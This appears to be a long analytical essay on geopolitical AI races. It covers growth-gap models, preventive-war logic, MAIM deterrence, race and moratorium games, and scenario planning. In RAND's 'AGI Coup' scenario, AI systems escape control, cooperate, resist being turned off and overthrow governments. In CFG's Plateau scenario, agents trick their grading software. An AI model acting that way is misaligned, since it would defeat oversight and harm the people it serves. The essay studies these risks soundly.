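The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the leader's head start, which lasts between three months and two years and then fades. Each λ measures how the current size of a gap affects its later growth. If λ is negative, the gap tends to close as the follower copies and invests. For example, a λ₁ of −0.14 would halve the technology gap in about five years. If λ₁ is positive, the leader is using its better AI to improve its AI further, and the technology gap widens on its own.

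The remaining terms describe how the gaps affect one another. Using AI widely produces data and experience that improve it (β), better AI gets used more (ρ), and higher income pays for more hardware (μ). When the leader tries to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, the shortage slows it down (τ), and it learns only from the AI it can run. If capital adjusts quickly to differences in productivity, the income gap is x + z, or x + h when hardware is the limit. The gap takes longer to appear if capital adjusts slowly.

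After the head start fades, the leader can still pull away if its technology is self-reinforcing, meaning that λ₁ is above zero. If λ₁ is 0.25 and the other terms are ignored, a leader whose technology starts out twice as good would see that advantage grow to four times in under three years and sixteen times in under six.

It can also pull away when technology diffuses. Sytsma calls one way of doing this a development flywheel, in which deployment improves the technology and better technology increases deployment. If hardware is plentiful and both λ₁ and λ₂ are negative, this happens when

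β·ρ > λ₁·λ₂

If λ₁ and λ₂ are both −0.2, each gap would halve in about three and a half years on its own. The product of λ₁ and λ₂ is then 0.04, so the flywheel outweighs this decay even if β and ρ are both as low as 0.3, which gives a product of 0.09.

If hardware is scarce, the leader can use its higher income to buy more of it, run more AI, learn from that and earn still more. With λ₁ negative and capital adjusting quickly, this is enough for the gaps to widen when

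β·μ > λ₁·(λ₃ + μ)

A chip shortage does not necessarily help the follower. It slows the leader at first, but the richer bloc can more easily afford to overcome the shortage.

Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times, drawing the uncertain values at random from wide ranges. The runs cover four lengths of head start and two speeds of capital adjustment, with 500 runs for each combination. At the top of the range, a two-year head start would leave the leader about seven times ahead in technology, deployment or hardware. The table shows how many runs converged and how many reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years.

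| Head start | Converged, fast capital | 100-fold gap, fast capital | Converged, slow capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 45.8% | 23.6% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 52.8% | 22.2% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 56.6% | 20.0% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 62.0% | 20.2% | 58.4% |

To open a 100-fold gap in 20 years, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points faster than the follower every year. A longer head start makes such a gap more common but hardly changes the share of runs in which the two countries converge. That share depends almost entirely on how strong feedback and diffusion are. A lead of any size fades if diffusion is stronger and grows if feedback is stronger.

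In the remaining 16 to 38 per cent of runs, the gaps were on course to widen without limit but had not reached 100-fold by year 20. Sytsma counts these as decisive economic advantages too, but few people would use that term for the average gap at year 20, when the leader's income was only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 (96 per cent) included self-reinforcing technology. The hardware loop produced another 80, and the flywheel alone produced two. The flywheel's condition is easy to meet within Sytsma's ranges, but deployment usually outgrows the available hardware before the gap gets very large. The runs with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and the others usually took longer.

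Sytsma then asks what happens if the follower intervenes once the leader's income is five times its own. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and limits how quickly it can build more hardware. At medium strength, this prevents the 100-fold gap in 6 per cent of the cases with self-reinforcing technology and 68 per cent of the others. "Ecosystem containment" uses technical standards and purchasing rules to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets. At medium strength, it prevents the gap in under 1 per cent of the cases with self-reinforcing technology and about 15 per cent of the others. Acting earlier helps, but even strong denial prevents the gap in only about a quarter of the cases with self-reinforcing technology.

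A follower can deny the leader chips only if it controls something the leader needs, and the model does not cover how it would gain that control. The figures for cases without self-reinforcing technology also come from only about 80 runs.

### What the percentages mean

Sytsma draws λ₁ uniformly from −0.30 to 0.50. Values above zero mean an intelligence explosion, so he assumes one in about 62 per cent of the runs. He does not claim that an explosion is likely, and he chose wide ranges because nobody knows the true values. The share of runs with a given outcome therefore depends on those ranges and is not the probability of that outcome.

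The results are more informative when split by the sign of λ₁. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have a positive λ₁, and 1,942 of those, or roughly 78 per cent, reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, 82 did, or about 5 per cent. Someone who accepts all the other ranges but gives an explosion (a positive λ₁) a 10 per cent chance should expect a 100-fold gap about 13 per cent of the time, rising to about 70 per cent if they give it a 90 per cent chance. The figure across all the runs is 51 per cent because most of the range for λ₁ is positive.

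The top of that range also matters. To get it, Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software doubles in efficiency every six months, which is a logarithmic growth rate of about 1.4 a year. He supposes that automated research makes progress four times as fast, that half of software progress counts towards the quality of AI, and that a quarter of the extra speed remains with the leader after diffusion:

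0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this down to 0.50. The quarter is an assumption about diffusion, one of the main things in dispute. The calculation also gives how fast the technology gap grows, whereas λ₁ multiplies the existing gap. The two are equal only when the leader's technology is about 2.7 times as good as the follower's, so 0.50 is too high for larger leads and too low for smaller ones.

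The result that an explosion is hard to stop also depends on the ranges. Medium-strength denial reduces λ₁ by 0.04. Only 8 per cent of the positive values in the range are below 0.04, so in nearly all explosion cases the technology gap continues to feed itself after the intervention. A follower that kept stealing the leader's best models might reduce λ₁ by much more, but the package does not include theft.

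The simulations draw each value independently, although if technology spread quickly, its use probably would too. They also hold each value fixed throughout a run. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap grew, some gaps that widen forever in the simulations would level off at a large but finite size.

Sytsma also relaxes the assumption that AGI can replace human labour perfectly, and finds that imperfect substitution would change how quickly deployment raises income but would not rule out a decisive advantage. He does not run a similar check for loss of control, so the results apply only to scenarios where it does not happen. The model also leaves out alliances and trade in goods, which are central to Davidson's argument.

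Sytsma says that a decisive economic advantage does not mean the leading country can compel others. The United States, for example, has an economy about 15 times the size of Russia's but cannot simply impose its will on Russia, which has nuclear weapons.

### How much a lead in years is worth

Other growth models produce much smaller gaps. Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential*, compares two futures for one advanced economy. In "Tool World", AI makes human workers and researchers more productive but cannot replace them. In "Agent World", AI can replace them, and the number of AI workers grows with investment in computing power. The two worlds are identical in 2025, and Sytsma simulates each 1,000 times up to 2045.

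Agent World grows 3.8 percentage points faster per year than Tool World on average, and by 2045 its economy is about 3.6 times as large. A few extreme runs pull these averages up. The median difference is 2.6 points a year, which compounds to an economy only about 1.7 times as large. The result depends most on how many AI workers a given amount of computing power can support. In about 2 per cent of runs, Agent World has so little computing power and such inefficient agents that Tool World grows faster.

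The model compares two futures for the same economy, not two rival countries. Treating them as rivals would favor the leader, because the follower would go 20 years without any autonomous AI. Like the later model, this one assumes that AI remains under control, but also that society adopts it without serious disruption. Even so, the typical gap is far too small for one economy to make the other irrelevant.

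In a more realistic scenario, the follower country would adopt AI late. Latham-Proença's *Catch-up growth after AI* (2026) calculates how much poorer countries would lose from such a delay. An accompanying post from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026), compares these countries to a cyclist riding 30 seconds behind another. When the leader starts downhill, the distance between them grows, even though the second rider is still 30 seconds behind.

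In the model, firms automate a task once a machine can do it more cheaply than a person. Machine costs fall at the same rate everywhere, but poorer countries reach this point later because their wages are lower and their machines are more expensive to finance and run. Coefficient Giving uses the example of a robot that costs $50,000 a year. It saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who costs $65,000, but not one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who costs $2,000. If machine costs halve every three years, a country whose ratio of machine costs to labour costs is ten times as high as another's automates each task about ten years later.

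In Latham-Proença's central scenario, full automation takes 15 years in the leading economies and raises their growth from 2 to 18 per cent a year. The 18 per cent comes from another model and is not an estimate based on data. Poorer countries later get the same boost of 16 percentage points. A country that gets it ten years late ends up poorer than it would have been without the delay by a factor of

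e^(0.16 × 10) ≈ 4.95

This compares the same country with and without the delay, so it excludes any income gap that existed before AI. The new gap widens for 25 years and then stops. If only half of the tasks people still do are automated, the boost is smaller and the same delay produces about a 1.8-fold gap.

After those 25 years, the gap could persist, or it could close because the boost fades or because poorer countries start to grow faster than rich ones. If growth kept accelerating, the gap would keep widening, as it does in Davidson's formula.

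The formula for a late boost also applies to rivals that are much closer together. With the same boost, a country six months behind would be only about 8 per cent poorer than if it had kept up. If the leading economy doubled every year, it would grow by about 40 per cent in six months, and if it doubled every month, it would grow more than 60-fold. A six-month lead in AI could therefore be minor or overwhelming, depending on how fast the economy grows during those months. If the economy doubled yearly, as Davidson expects physical capital to do soon after AGI, the leader would gain a substantial advantage but would not come close to outgrowing the world.

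## What would a state do if it expected to fall behind?

A government that expected to fall permanently behind might attack while it still had a chance of winning, sabotage its rival's AI projects, speed up its own, or offer a deal in which both sides slow down. These options go beyond Davidson's thought experiment, which leaves out war, and Sytsma's model, in which the worst a follower can do is withhold chips or markets. Researchers have modelled each of the four options, and their results depend heavily on how bad they assume it is to come second.

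### The commitment problem

War destroys things that the two sides could have divided, so governments that agree on how a war would go should both prefer a peaceful deal. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), Fearon asked why they sometimes fight anyway. One of his answers is the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise to keep to today's terms, but nothing will hold it to that promise once it can demand more. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while its odds are better. In 2006 the political scientist Robert Powell showed that such a war can happen even if both sides know everything about each other's strength and aims.

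In a simple version of the model, a rising state and a declining state divide a prize worth 1 every year, such as influence over a region. If they fight, the winner takes the whole prize from then on. The declining state's choice depends on four numbers:

- p₁, the rising state's chance of winning a war now
- p₂, its chance of winning a war next year or later
- c, what war costs the declining state each year, as a share of the prize
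- d, how much the declining state values next year compared with this year, between 0 and 1

Fighting now gives the declining state 1 − p₁ − c a year on average, which adds up to (1 − p₁ − c)/(1 − d) over all future years. If it waits, the most its rival can offer is the whole prize this year. From next year the rival will offer only what the declining state could get by fighting then, which is 1 − p₂ − c a year. The declining state therefore fights if

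(1 − p₁ − c)/(1 − d) > 1 + d·(1 − p₂ − c)/(1 − d)

This simplifies to p₂ > (p₁ + c(1 − d))/d. If the two are evenly matched (p₁ = 0.5), with c = 0.05 and d = 0.9, war becomes the better choice once p₂ passes about 0.56. A rise of about six percentage points in the rival's chances is enough, even if the rival gives up everything for a year.

A nuclear war would cost far more. The simplified formula no longer applies if c is 0.5, because it assumes that the declining state would fight next year for a negative payoff when it could surrender and get zero. The threshold it gives, 0.61, is therefore wrong. After correcting for this, war now is worth zero and waiting is worth at least 1, so the state does better to wait. For these values of p₁ and d, any cost of 0.4 or more rules out preventive war, however far the rival is about to pull ahead.

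But c measures the destruction from war relative to what is at stake. If a government cares twice as much about what is at stake because its survival depends on it, the same destruction counts as 0.25 instead of 0.5, and war becomes the better choice again once p₂ passes about 0.58. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, accordingly warn that a state might accept a risk of nuclear war to avoid a threat to its existence.

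### How AI changes the calculation

AI could affect the size of the shift, its speed and how much anyone knows about it.

Fearon's chapter in the volume by Kreps and colleagues implies that the shift in power between nuclear states would be small. He compares war before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins, and a crisis between nuclear powers to an auction, in which each side bids by accepting more risk of nuclear war. If AGI makes a country richer without making its nuclear rivals safe to attack, p₂ stays close to p₁ and those rivals have little reason to start a preventive war.

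Speed matters because a slow shift gives the rising state time to compensate the declining one. If the same evenly matched states have c at 0.05 and the rising state's chance of winning goes from 50 to 90 per cent in a single year, the declining state attacks. If the rise is spread over eight yearly steps of five percentage points, there is a deal each year that both states prefer to war, although in the first year the rising state has to hand over 90 per cent of the prize. An intelligence explosion is dangerous in this model because it could compress those steps into one.

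The declining state will also be unsure whether the shift is coming. Suppose it sees some chance that its rival will jump from 50 to 90 per cent, and otherwise expects no change. Attacking is the better choice if that chance exceeds about 15 per cent at a war cost of 0.05, or about 44 per cent at a cost of 0.3. Rendall and colleagues suspect that policymakers will put the chance much lower, since they have no experience of superintelligence and may dismiss it as science fiction. They think this would change if a rival's AI were visibly going through an intelligence explosion.

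Secrecy can prevent an attack, because a government has no reason to strike a programme it doesn't know about. But it can also provoke one, because a government that suspects a secret programme is hard to reassure. Sarah Kreps, in her chapter of the same volume, considers the long, uncertain period before AGI more dangerous than its arrival. She recommends moving through it quickly, with enough openness about test results and computing power for other governments to follow progress. She also hopes that rivals will use AGI to simulate crises and so misread each other less.

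Openness could prevent wars that start from a misjudgement. It would do less about the commitment problem, which arises even when both sides are fully informed. A declining state would have more reason to attack if openness left it convinced that a sudden shift was certain. Miles Brundage, another contributor, separately objects to speed, arguing that companies in a hurry already cut corners on safety and security.

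### Can the leader promise restraint?

In the model, a binding promise is impossible by assumption. Patell and Guest ask whether the United States could make one anyway, by convincing its adversaries that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival.

They see two main difficulties. Good behaviour today is weak evidence of how the United States would act if other countries could no longer constrain it, and a financial penalty that looks enormous now might be trivial after AI has transformed the economy. American leaders and their aims could also change. A public promise would offer little security, since voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gained by it.

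Patell and Guest therefore consider arrangements that would be harder to reverse. The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it does not control and use them remotely. The host could then seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone, though an American government with overwhelming power might take them back. The United States could also build missiles with a lock that disables them over a rival's territory, but the rival would have to verify that nobody had removed the lock and that no missiles without it existed. Patell and Guest accept that such measures are far outside current politics.

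They are more hopeful about adversaries who are uncertain. In the example with a 15 per cent threshold, the United States could prevent the attack by reducing a rival's fear from 20 to 10 per cent, without having to prove its good intentions. The reassurance would need to last only until the rival caught up.

In his chapter, Karl Mueller describes three ways a state can prevent an attack: reassuring its rivals, protecting its AI projects (for example, by hiding or duplicating data centres), and threatening to retaliate. Protection is expensive because an attacker can choose the weakest of many targets, and threats work poorly against sabotage that nobody can trace. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) favour making the United States resilient enough to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than trying to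 win the race or slow it down.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang expect states to rely on threats. They predict that a great power would fear for its survival if a rival were about to develop superintelligence alone, and would stop the rival with cyberattacks on data centres or, if necessary, physical strikes on computing and energy infrastructure. If every state expects this, none can gain by racing ahead. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. They think states are already in this situation and that governments should try to make it more stable.

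The proposal assigns no numerical payoffs to its two players, a leader and a follower, but it depends on how each ranks the outcomes. The follower must prefer risking war to being dominated, and the leader must prefer giving up its chance of dominance to risking war. Neither then develops superintelligence alone. If the leader valued dominance as highly as the follower feared it, the same threats would lead to war.

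Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, splits the argument into three steps, with the United States as the leader and China as the follower. He gives a 70 per cent chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone gets superintelligence. If China does expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it will carry out attacks that delay American AI by at least six months. If it does so, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States will back down. Multiplied together, these estimates give about a 25 per cent chance that MAIM describes what will happen.

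*Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, a RAND essay critical of MAIM, argues that intelligence about a rival's progress would hardly be reliable enough to justify starting a war. Delaney, drawing partly on a response to critics by Hendrycks and a colleague, replies that China is good at espionage, that American AI companies are not very secure, and that an intelligence explosion lasting months or years would leave time to notice it. But spies can report what a laboratory is doing more easily than they can predict its consequences, and Delaney notes that many influential people in China doubt that current methods will lead to superintelligence. MAIM also requires progress to be slow enough for the follower to notice, though if it is too slow, the leader may never gain an advantage worth fighting over.

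The RAND essay also objects that there is no obvious threshold for an attack. A country can add chips and enlarge its training runs gradually, without taking any single step that seems to justify a war. Delaney answers that a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly when a NATO country would shoot down one of its aircraft, but it is more careful than it would be if none ever did. An attacker can also start with cyberattacks and minor sabotage to show the leader where the limits are. But early attacks would also give the leader a reason and some time to protect its data centres, which would make later attacks less effective.

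Another objection is that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Delaney thinks the number of important targets is smaller, because computing power is still concentrated in a few places. China might also plant malicious code in American models, or claim that it had, so that the United States could not trust them for military use. As a last resort, it could set off nuclear weapons high above the United States to destroy electronics, which might delay AI by years. The objection still partly holds, because this last option is a nuclear attack and the United States might respond to it as one.

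Delaney points out that people who favour MAIM should want data centres far from cities, so that an attack kills fewer people, and should not want the best possible cybersecurity, because rivals need to see what is going on. Weak security would also let rivals steal the models, and a government that plans to copy its rival's AI has little reason to destroy it. Mueller suggests that China might prefer to copy the models, and might let the United States get to AGI first because it expects to make better use of the technology.

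### When both sides can race or slow down

Sabotage is unnecessary if both countries would rather develop AI carefully. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models the choice between careful and accelerated development as a game between two identical countries. One country will build AGI first and benefit more than the other. If both make the same choice, each has an even chance of being first. If only one accelerates, the careful country's chance drops below one half. Acceleration by either country also harms both.

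For example, let A be 10, B be 2 and x be 0.25. The table shows one country's expected payoff when the shared harm is 1 and when it is 3.

| Its own choice | Its rival's choice | Payoff if the harm is 1 | Payoff if the harm is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | Careful | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Careful | 7 | 5 |
| Careful | Accelerated | 3 | 1 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 3 |

With a harm of 1, each country does better by accelerating whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both were careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. With a harm of 3, a country that expects its rival to be careful does better by being careful too. The game stops being a prisoner's dilemma when the harm exceeds what a country can gain by accelerating alone, which is (0.5 − x)(A − B), or 2 in this example.

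Even then, each country accelerates if it expects the other to. Abraham and colleagues assume that one reckless country causes as much harm as two, so a country whose rival is already racing would be no safer if it held back, however large the harm.

In another version of the model, AGI may or may not arrive in each round, and countries earn something from ordinary AI while they wait. Cooperation is easier if careful development earns more in the meantime and AGI seems far away. With a harm of 1, a country gains 1 by being the only one to accelerate in the round when AGI arrives. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in each round, careful development has to earn only about 0.11 more per round than acceleration to remove the temptation. If the chance is 50 per cent, it has to earn 1 more.

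Katzke and Futerman (2024) believe that the race to superintelligence is already a problem of trust, not a prisoner's dilemma. People who want to race usually assume that superintelligence would give a decisive military advantage and that states care most about survival. Katzke and Futerman argue that, on those assumptions, a race would risk starting a war between great powers, losing control of the AI, and undermining liberal democracy. Their argument gives someone who fears all of these outcomes a reason not to race, but a government that thinks AI is easy to control can accept both assumptions and still want to race.

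### The moratorium game

In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) ask when self-interest alone would lead states to pause work on superintelligence. They model two states, a frontrunner and a laggard. A state gets a payoff of 1 if it wins the race safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both get −C if the winner loses control of its AI. A state that races has a 15 per cent chance of losing control if it wins, while a state that pauses has no such risk but is less likely to win.

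A state prefers to pause alongside a pausing rival if

C > (W/(1 − s))·(1 − e^(−B))·(1 − P) − 1

and prefers to pause even if its rival races if

C > (sW/(1 − s))·(e^B − 1)·(1 − P) − 1

Here s is the chance that a state keeps control if it races and wins, which is 0.85, and P is the state's chance of winning if both states make the same choice. B is the boost from racing, equal to (1 − s)/σ, where σ is technological uncertainty. If σ is 0.1, racing while an equally capable rival pauses raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to about 82 per cent.

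For two equally capable states, the formulas give these thresholds:

| Winner's advantage (W) | Uncertainty (σ) | C needed to pause if the rival pauses | C needed to pause if the rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

In the first row, both states race if C is below 1.6, meaning that they consider loss of control less than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. Between 1.6 and 8.9, each state does what it expects the other to do, so the outcome depends on trust. Above 8.9, each state pauses whatever it expects the other to do. Roussel and colleagues call these worlds Preemption, Trust and Safe Harmony. Safe Harmony has no counterpart in the game by Abraham and colleagues. It exists here because the danger depends on how careful the winner was, so a state that pauses while its rival races still has some chance of preventing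 a disaster by winning.

A large gap between the two states produces a fourth world, called Subversion. Suppose the frontrunner has a 95 per cent chance of winning if both make the same choice, with W at 1 and σ at 0.1. It will then pause whatever the laggard does, because racing would add little to its chances and might make it lose control of the AI. The laggard, which expects to lose, takes the risk of racing unless C exceeds about 3.9.

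Roussel and colleagues conclude that a moratorium can serve a state's interests, which follows from their assumptions. But in their model, when both states "pause", one of them still develops superintelligence and gets the full benefit of winning, with no risk. This is closer to careful development than to a moratorium, and it makes pausing look more attractive than it would if nobody could win. They describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but it measures how much luck affects the outcome, since one of the two states always wins. They also leave out preventive attacks, so a state that is behind and fears defeat can only race or pause.

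The paper cites warnings from scientists, opinion polls, summits and new government safety institutes as evidence that perceptions of C are rising. This evidence shows growing concern, but not whether any government considers loss of control 1.6 times as bad as winning is good.

A pause that depends on trust would also need a way to check that the other side was complying. In the last chapter of the volume on the AGI race, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe doubt that traditional arms control could do this, because military and civilian AI are often the same and inspectors would see too many secrets. They propose a cartel of leading states and companies that would make military AI recognisable, for example through watermarks or distinct hardware. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, finds a different basis for cooperation in a series of race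 games. In these games, risks that accumulate over time could give states a reason to stop the spread of dangerous AI.

### Countries that cannot win

Most countries could neither win such a race nor stop it by themselves. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*, the paper that predicts that the best AI's lead will keep growing, includes these middle powers alongside the two superpowers. The model's payoffs are close to all or nothing because it assumes that access to AI almost entirely determines who has power. In the model, if AI automates most AI research, the superpowers race until one of them gains a decisive strategic advantage, humans lose control of the AI, or a superpower that is falling behind starts a war.

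In this model, war is likely if the leader's progress is predictable or easy to see, because the laggard can then tell when it is running out of time. Kreps expects openness to make war less likely. The conclusions differ because the model assumes that coming second means total defeat, whereas Kreps assumes that most crises come from misunderstanding. If Fearon is right about nuclear weapons, total defeat is unlikely, and the model gives much less reason to expect war.

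Middle powers have some influence over the superpowers. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could withhold equipment and chips, but in the model, the superpowers would replace these suppliers within a handful of years. A middle power with nuclear weapons could threaten to use them, but it would struggle to specify what would trigger an attack, and it could not escalate gradually.

A middle power might therefore ally itself with one superpower and hope that it wins, a strategy the paper calls the "Vassal's Wager". This can succeed only if the superpower avoids a devastating war, wins the race and keeps control of its AI. Even then, the ally would also face the commitment problem, because nothing would force the winner to respect its independence.

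A follow-up paper, which eva b introduced on the forum LessWrong, recommends that middle powers join in a binding treaty to prevent superintelligence, without waiting for the superpowers to agree. If the coalition included the main suppliers of chips and chipmaking machines, it would have far more influence than any one member. But by the first paper's estimate, it would have only a few years to use that influence before the superpowers could manage without those suppliers.

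## The view that scenarios are for preparing, not predicting

A middle power has to decide whether to join such a treaty before it knows how long its influence over the superpowers will last. A superpower has to decide how many chips to sell abroad before it knows whether AI progress will speed up or stall. Many planners think nobody can put trustworthy probabilities on such questions, so they describe several contrasting futures and look for plans that would do reasonably well in most of them.

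Researchers at RAND call this situation "deep uncertainty". According to a RAND report quoted in *Scenario-based projections of social processes* (2011), it arises when analysts do not know, or decision-makers cannot agree on, how the main forces work, how likely different values of key parameters are, or how good each outcome would be. AGI meets all three conditions. Davidson disagrees with most economists about whether it would accelerate growth, Sytsma had to choose very wide ranges for his feedback terms, and governments may differ over how bad it is to come second.

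For such cases the RAND researchers recommend looking for robust strategies instead of optimal ones. One measure of robustness is regret, the difference between a plan's result in some future and the best result any available plan would have achieved there. Suppose a government has a fixed AI budget and three possible plans, and it scores each plan's results out of 10. The scores here are invented.

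| Plan | Lead in AI lasts | Rivals copy quickly | AI progress stalls | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spend it all on the most advanced models | 10 | 3 | 1 | 7 |
| Spend it all on putting AI to use | 2 | 8 | 8 | 8 |
| Spend half on each | 7 | 6 | 6 | 3 |

Splitting the budget is never the best plan, but it always comes within three points of the best. A government that doesn't know which future is coming might sensibly split its budget.

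### From nuclear war to oil prices

Herman Kahn, a strategist at RAND in the 1950s, made scenarios a tool of military planning. He thought officials who refused to imagine a nuclear war would make worse decisions about one. In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), he compared possible post-war Americas with 2 million to 160 million dead. In *The Year 2000* (1967), he and Anthony Wiener described scenarios as hypothetical sequences of events that draw attention to causes and decision points.

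Pierre Wack and his colleagues at the oil company Shell adapted the method for business in the early 1970s. Most of the industry expected plentiful, cheap oil. Wack's team noticed that some exporting countries would soon earn more than they could usefully spend, which gave them a reason to leave oil in the ground. The team wrote scenarios in which producers restricted supply and prices jumped. After war broke out in the Middle East in October 1973, the price of oil roughly quadrupled within months. Wack later said that Shell reacted faster than its competitors because its managers had already thought through such a shock.

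Wack separated what is uncertain from what is already on its way. If heavy rain falls on the upper Ganges, a flood downstream is close to certain, and a planner should put it in every scenario.

In *God Gave Physics the Easy Problems* (2000), Steven Bernstein, Richard Ned Lebow, Janice Gross Stein and Steven Weber argued that international relations scholars should use scenarios. Physicists can often isolate a few forces and repeat an experiment, but states learn from each crisis and behave differently in the next. The four thought their field was more like evolutionary biology, which can explain how a species arose but cannot predict the next one. They proposed that scholars reason forward by writing down chains of causes in advance, then checking which links hold as events unfold. Lebow's counterfactuals apply much the same reasoning to the past.

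### The Israeli-Palestinian relationship in 2002

Lebow, Stein and Weber had already tried this with eleven other scholars. Stein, Barnett and colleagues (1998), in *Five scenarios of the Israel-Palestinian relationship in 2002*, describe a method with seven steps:

1. Identify the driving forces.
2. Specify what is already determined.
3. Identify the critical uncertainties.
4. Write scenarios with clear plots.
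5. Work out early indicators for each scenario.
6. Consider what each scenario implies.
7. List "wild cards", events outside the main plots that could change the situation dramatically.

The group had taken only the first four steps when it published. It chose 2002 because that was far enough away to be uncertain and close enough for its members to check their reasoning.

The group defined the possible outcomes with four questions: whether there would be violence, whether the two sides would negotiate an agreement, whether the Palestinians would control more territory than in 1997, and whether they would have an independent state or only autonomy. Two possible answers to each gave 16 combinations. The group dropped the eight peaceful ones because none of its members thought any outcome could come about without significant violence. It dropped two more because no Palestinian leader would sign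 an agreement that added no territory.

It also dropped the scenario of an independent state on much more land without an agreement, arguing that Israel would withdraw only as part of a negotiated deal. But in one of the five scenarios it kept, Israel hands over land on its own initiative. Stein and colleagues expected such contradictions because three smaller groups had written the scenarios separately.

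Each scenario is a chain of causes. In one, negotiations fail while a weak centrist government in Israel fears that removing settlers would start a civil war. After a series of attacks, the government announces that it is separating from the Palestinians for good. Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, has tied his career to the peace process and can survive only by making a dramatic gesture, so he declares a state on the land he already controls. Israel tolerates the new state without recognising it.

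At their first meeting, the scholars quickly agreed that they expected a two-state solution. Listing what it would require made them much less confident.

None of the five scenarios came true. The second intifada, a Palestinian uprising, began in September 2000, and in the spring of 2002 Israeli forces reoccupied much of the West Bank. The group was right to expect violence, and its fourth scenario, in which there is no agreement and violence increases, came closest. But that scenario assumed that Israel had little desire to return to Palestinian cities, and that attacks inside Israel would stay below the level at which the public would demand a return.

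A planner could have used the scenario even though it would count as a failed forecast, because the assumption that failed was on its list. The fifth step would have turned that assumption into an indicator, and sustained attacks inside Israel would then have been a warning to readers that the scenario was breaking down.

### How axes produce scenarios

The group's four questions are what planners call "axes". Each additional yes-or-no question doubles the number of scenarios, so two questions give four and three give eight. The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a European think tank, began its work on AI with 25 factors. Even if each had only two possible values, they could combine in more than 33 million ways. Planners therefore pick a few questions that matter a great deal and have uncertain answers. They also prefer independent questions, because otherwise some combinations make no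 sense.

*Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) presents the five scenarios that CFG developed from this list. The two main questions are whether automated research leads to rapid progress, and whether one actor or several will dominate development. Each scenario has two endings.

In the "Plateau" scenario, developers run short of good training data, AI agents learn to trick the software that grades them, and investors lose interest. Officials stop expecting AI to provide a decisive military edge, and talk of an arms race fades. In 2027 the leading company stakes everything on one enormous training run. In one ending, the result is disappointing, and AI becomes a useful everyday tool. In the other, the run succeeds, but within four months a competitor releases a similar model that anyone can download, so neither the leading company nor its country gains lasting power. Hackers remove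 the downloadable model's safeguards and use it to attack businesses and local governments.

A CFG scenario has AI progress levelling off by late 2026, which has not happened. This is a reason to give the scenario less weight, though it does not refute it, since nobody offered it as a forecast. Deciding how much less weight to give it requires judging how probable it is.

### RAND's eight futures

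RAND has also produced scenarios about AGI, which it defines as AI that can perform any intellectual task a human can. In *How Artificial General Intelligence Could Affect the Rise and Fall of Nations*, Pavel, Ke and colleagues (2025) assume that AGI is possible and will transform the world. They showed some draft scenarios to experts in 26 interviews, then revised and expanded the set. They chose scenarios for the size of their effects rather than their likelihood, reasoning that even a small chance of catastrophe can justify preparation.

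One axis is whether several actors race closely or one leads. The other is who gains.

| Who gains | Several actors race closely | One actor leads |
|---|---|---|
| The United States | **Multilateral Coalition of Democracies Leads:** the United States and its allies adopt AGI quickly and keep chips from their rivals | **The New '90s:** the US government controls AGI, and other countries reach it more than a year later |
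| US adversaries | **Cold War 2:** China draws roughly level, and both sides build AGI into their armed forces | **Authoritarian Advantage:** China gains by using AGI widely in industry and surveillance |
| Neither | **The Wild Frontier:** AGI is cheap, and companies, criminals and political radicals all get it | **The AGI Coup:** AI systems escape human control and work together |
| Nobody, because development halts | **The Corked Bottle:** an accident leads to a treaty, which both superpowers evade | **Mushroom Cloud Computing:** China fears permanent decline and turns to military force |

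The first-mover claim is clearly true only in The New '90s. In Authoritarian Advantage, China wins because it is better at using AGI, whether or not it built AGI first. Pavel and colleagues also say it is unclear whether technical leadership would bring a geopolitical advantage, since a country that follows quickly might get most of the benefits.

States lose power in two of the futures. In The Wild Frontier, governments run short of resources to deal with newly capable companies and criminal groups at the same time. In The AGI Coup, a few companies rush to deploy AI in important roles, including military ones. The systems develop goals of their own and become so essential that nobody can turn them off, even after people notice them misbehaving.

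This scenario requires human overseers to trust automated judgements too much, and the AI systems to cooperate well enough to overthrow governments. Pavel and colleagues do not try to explain how the overthrow would happen, so the scenario is more a list of conditions than a causal chain. No future in the set ends with a single company in charge.

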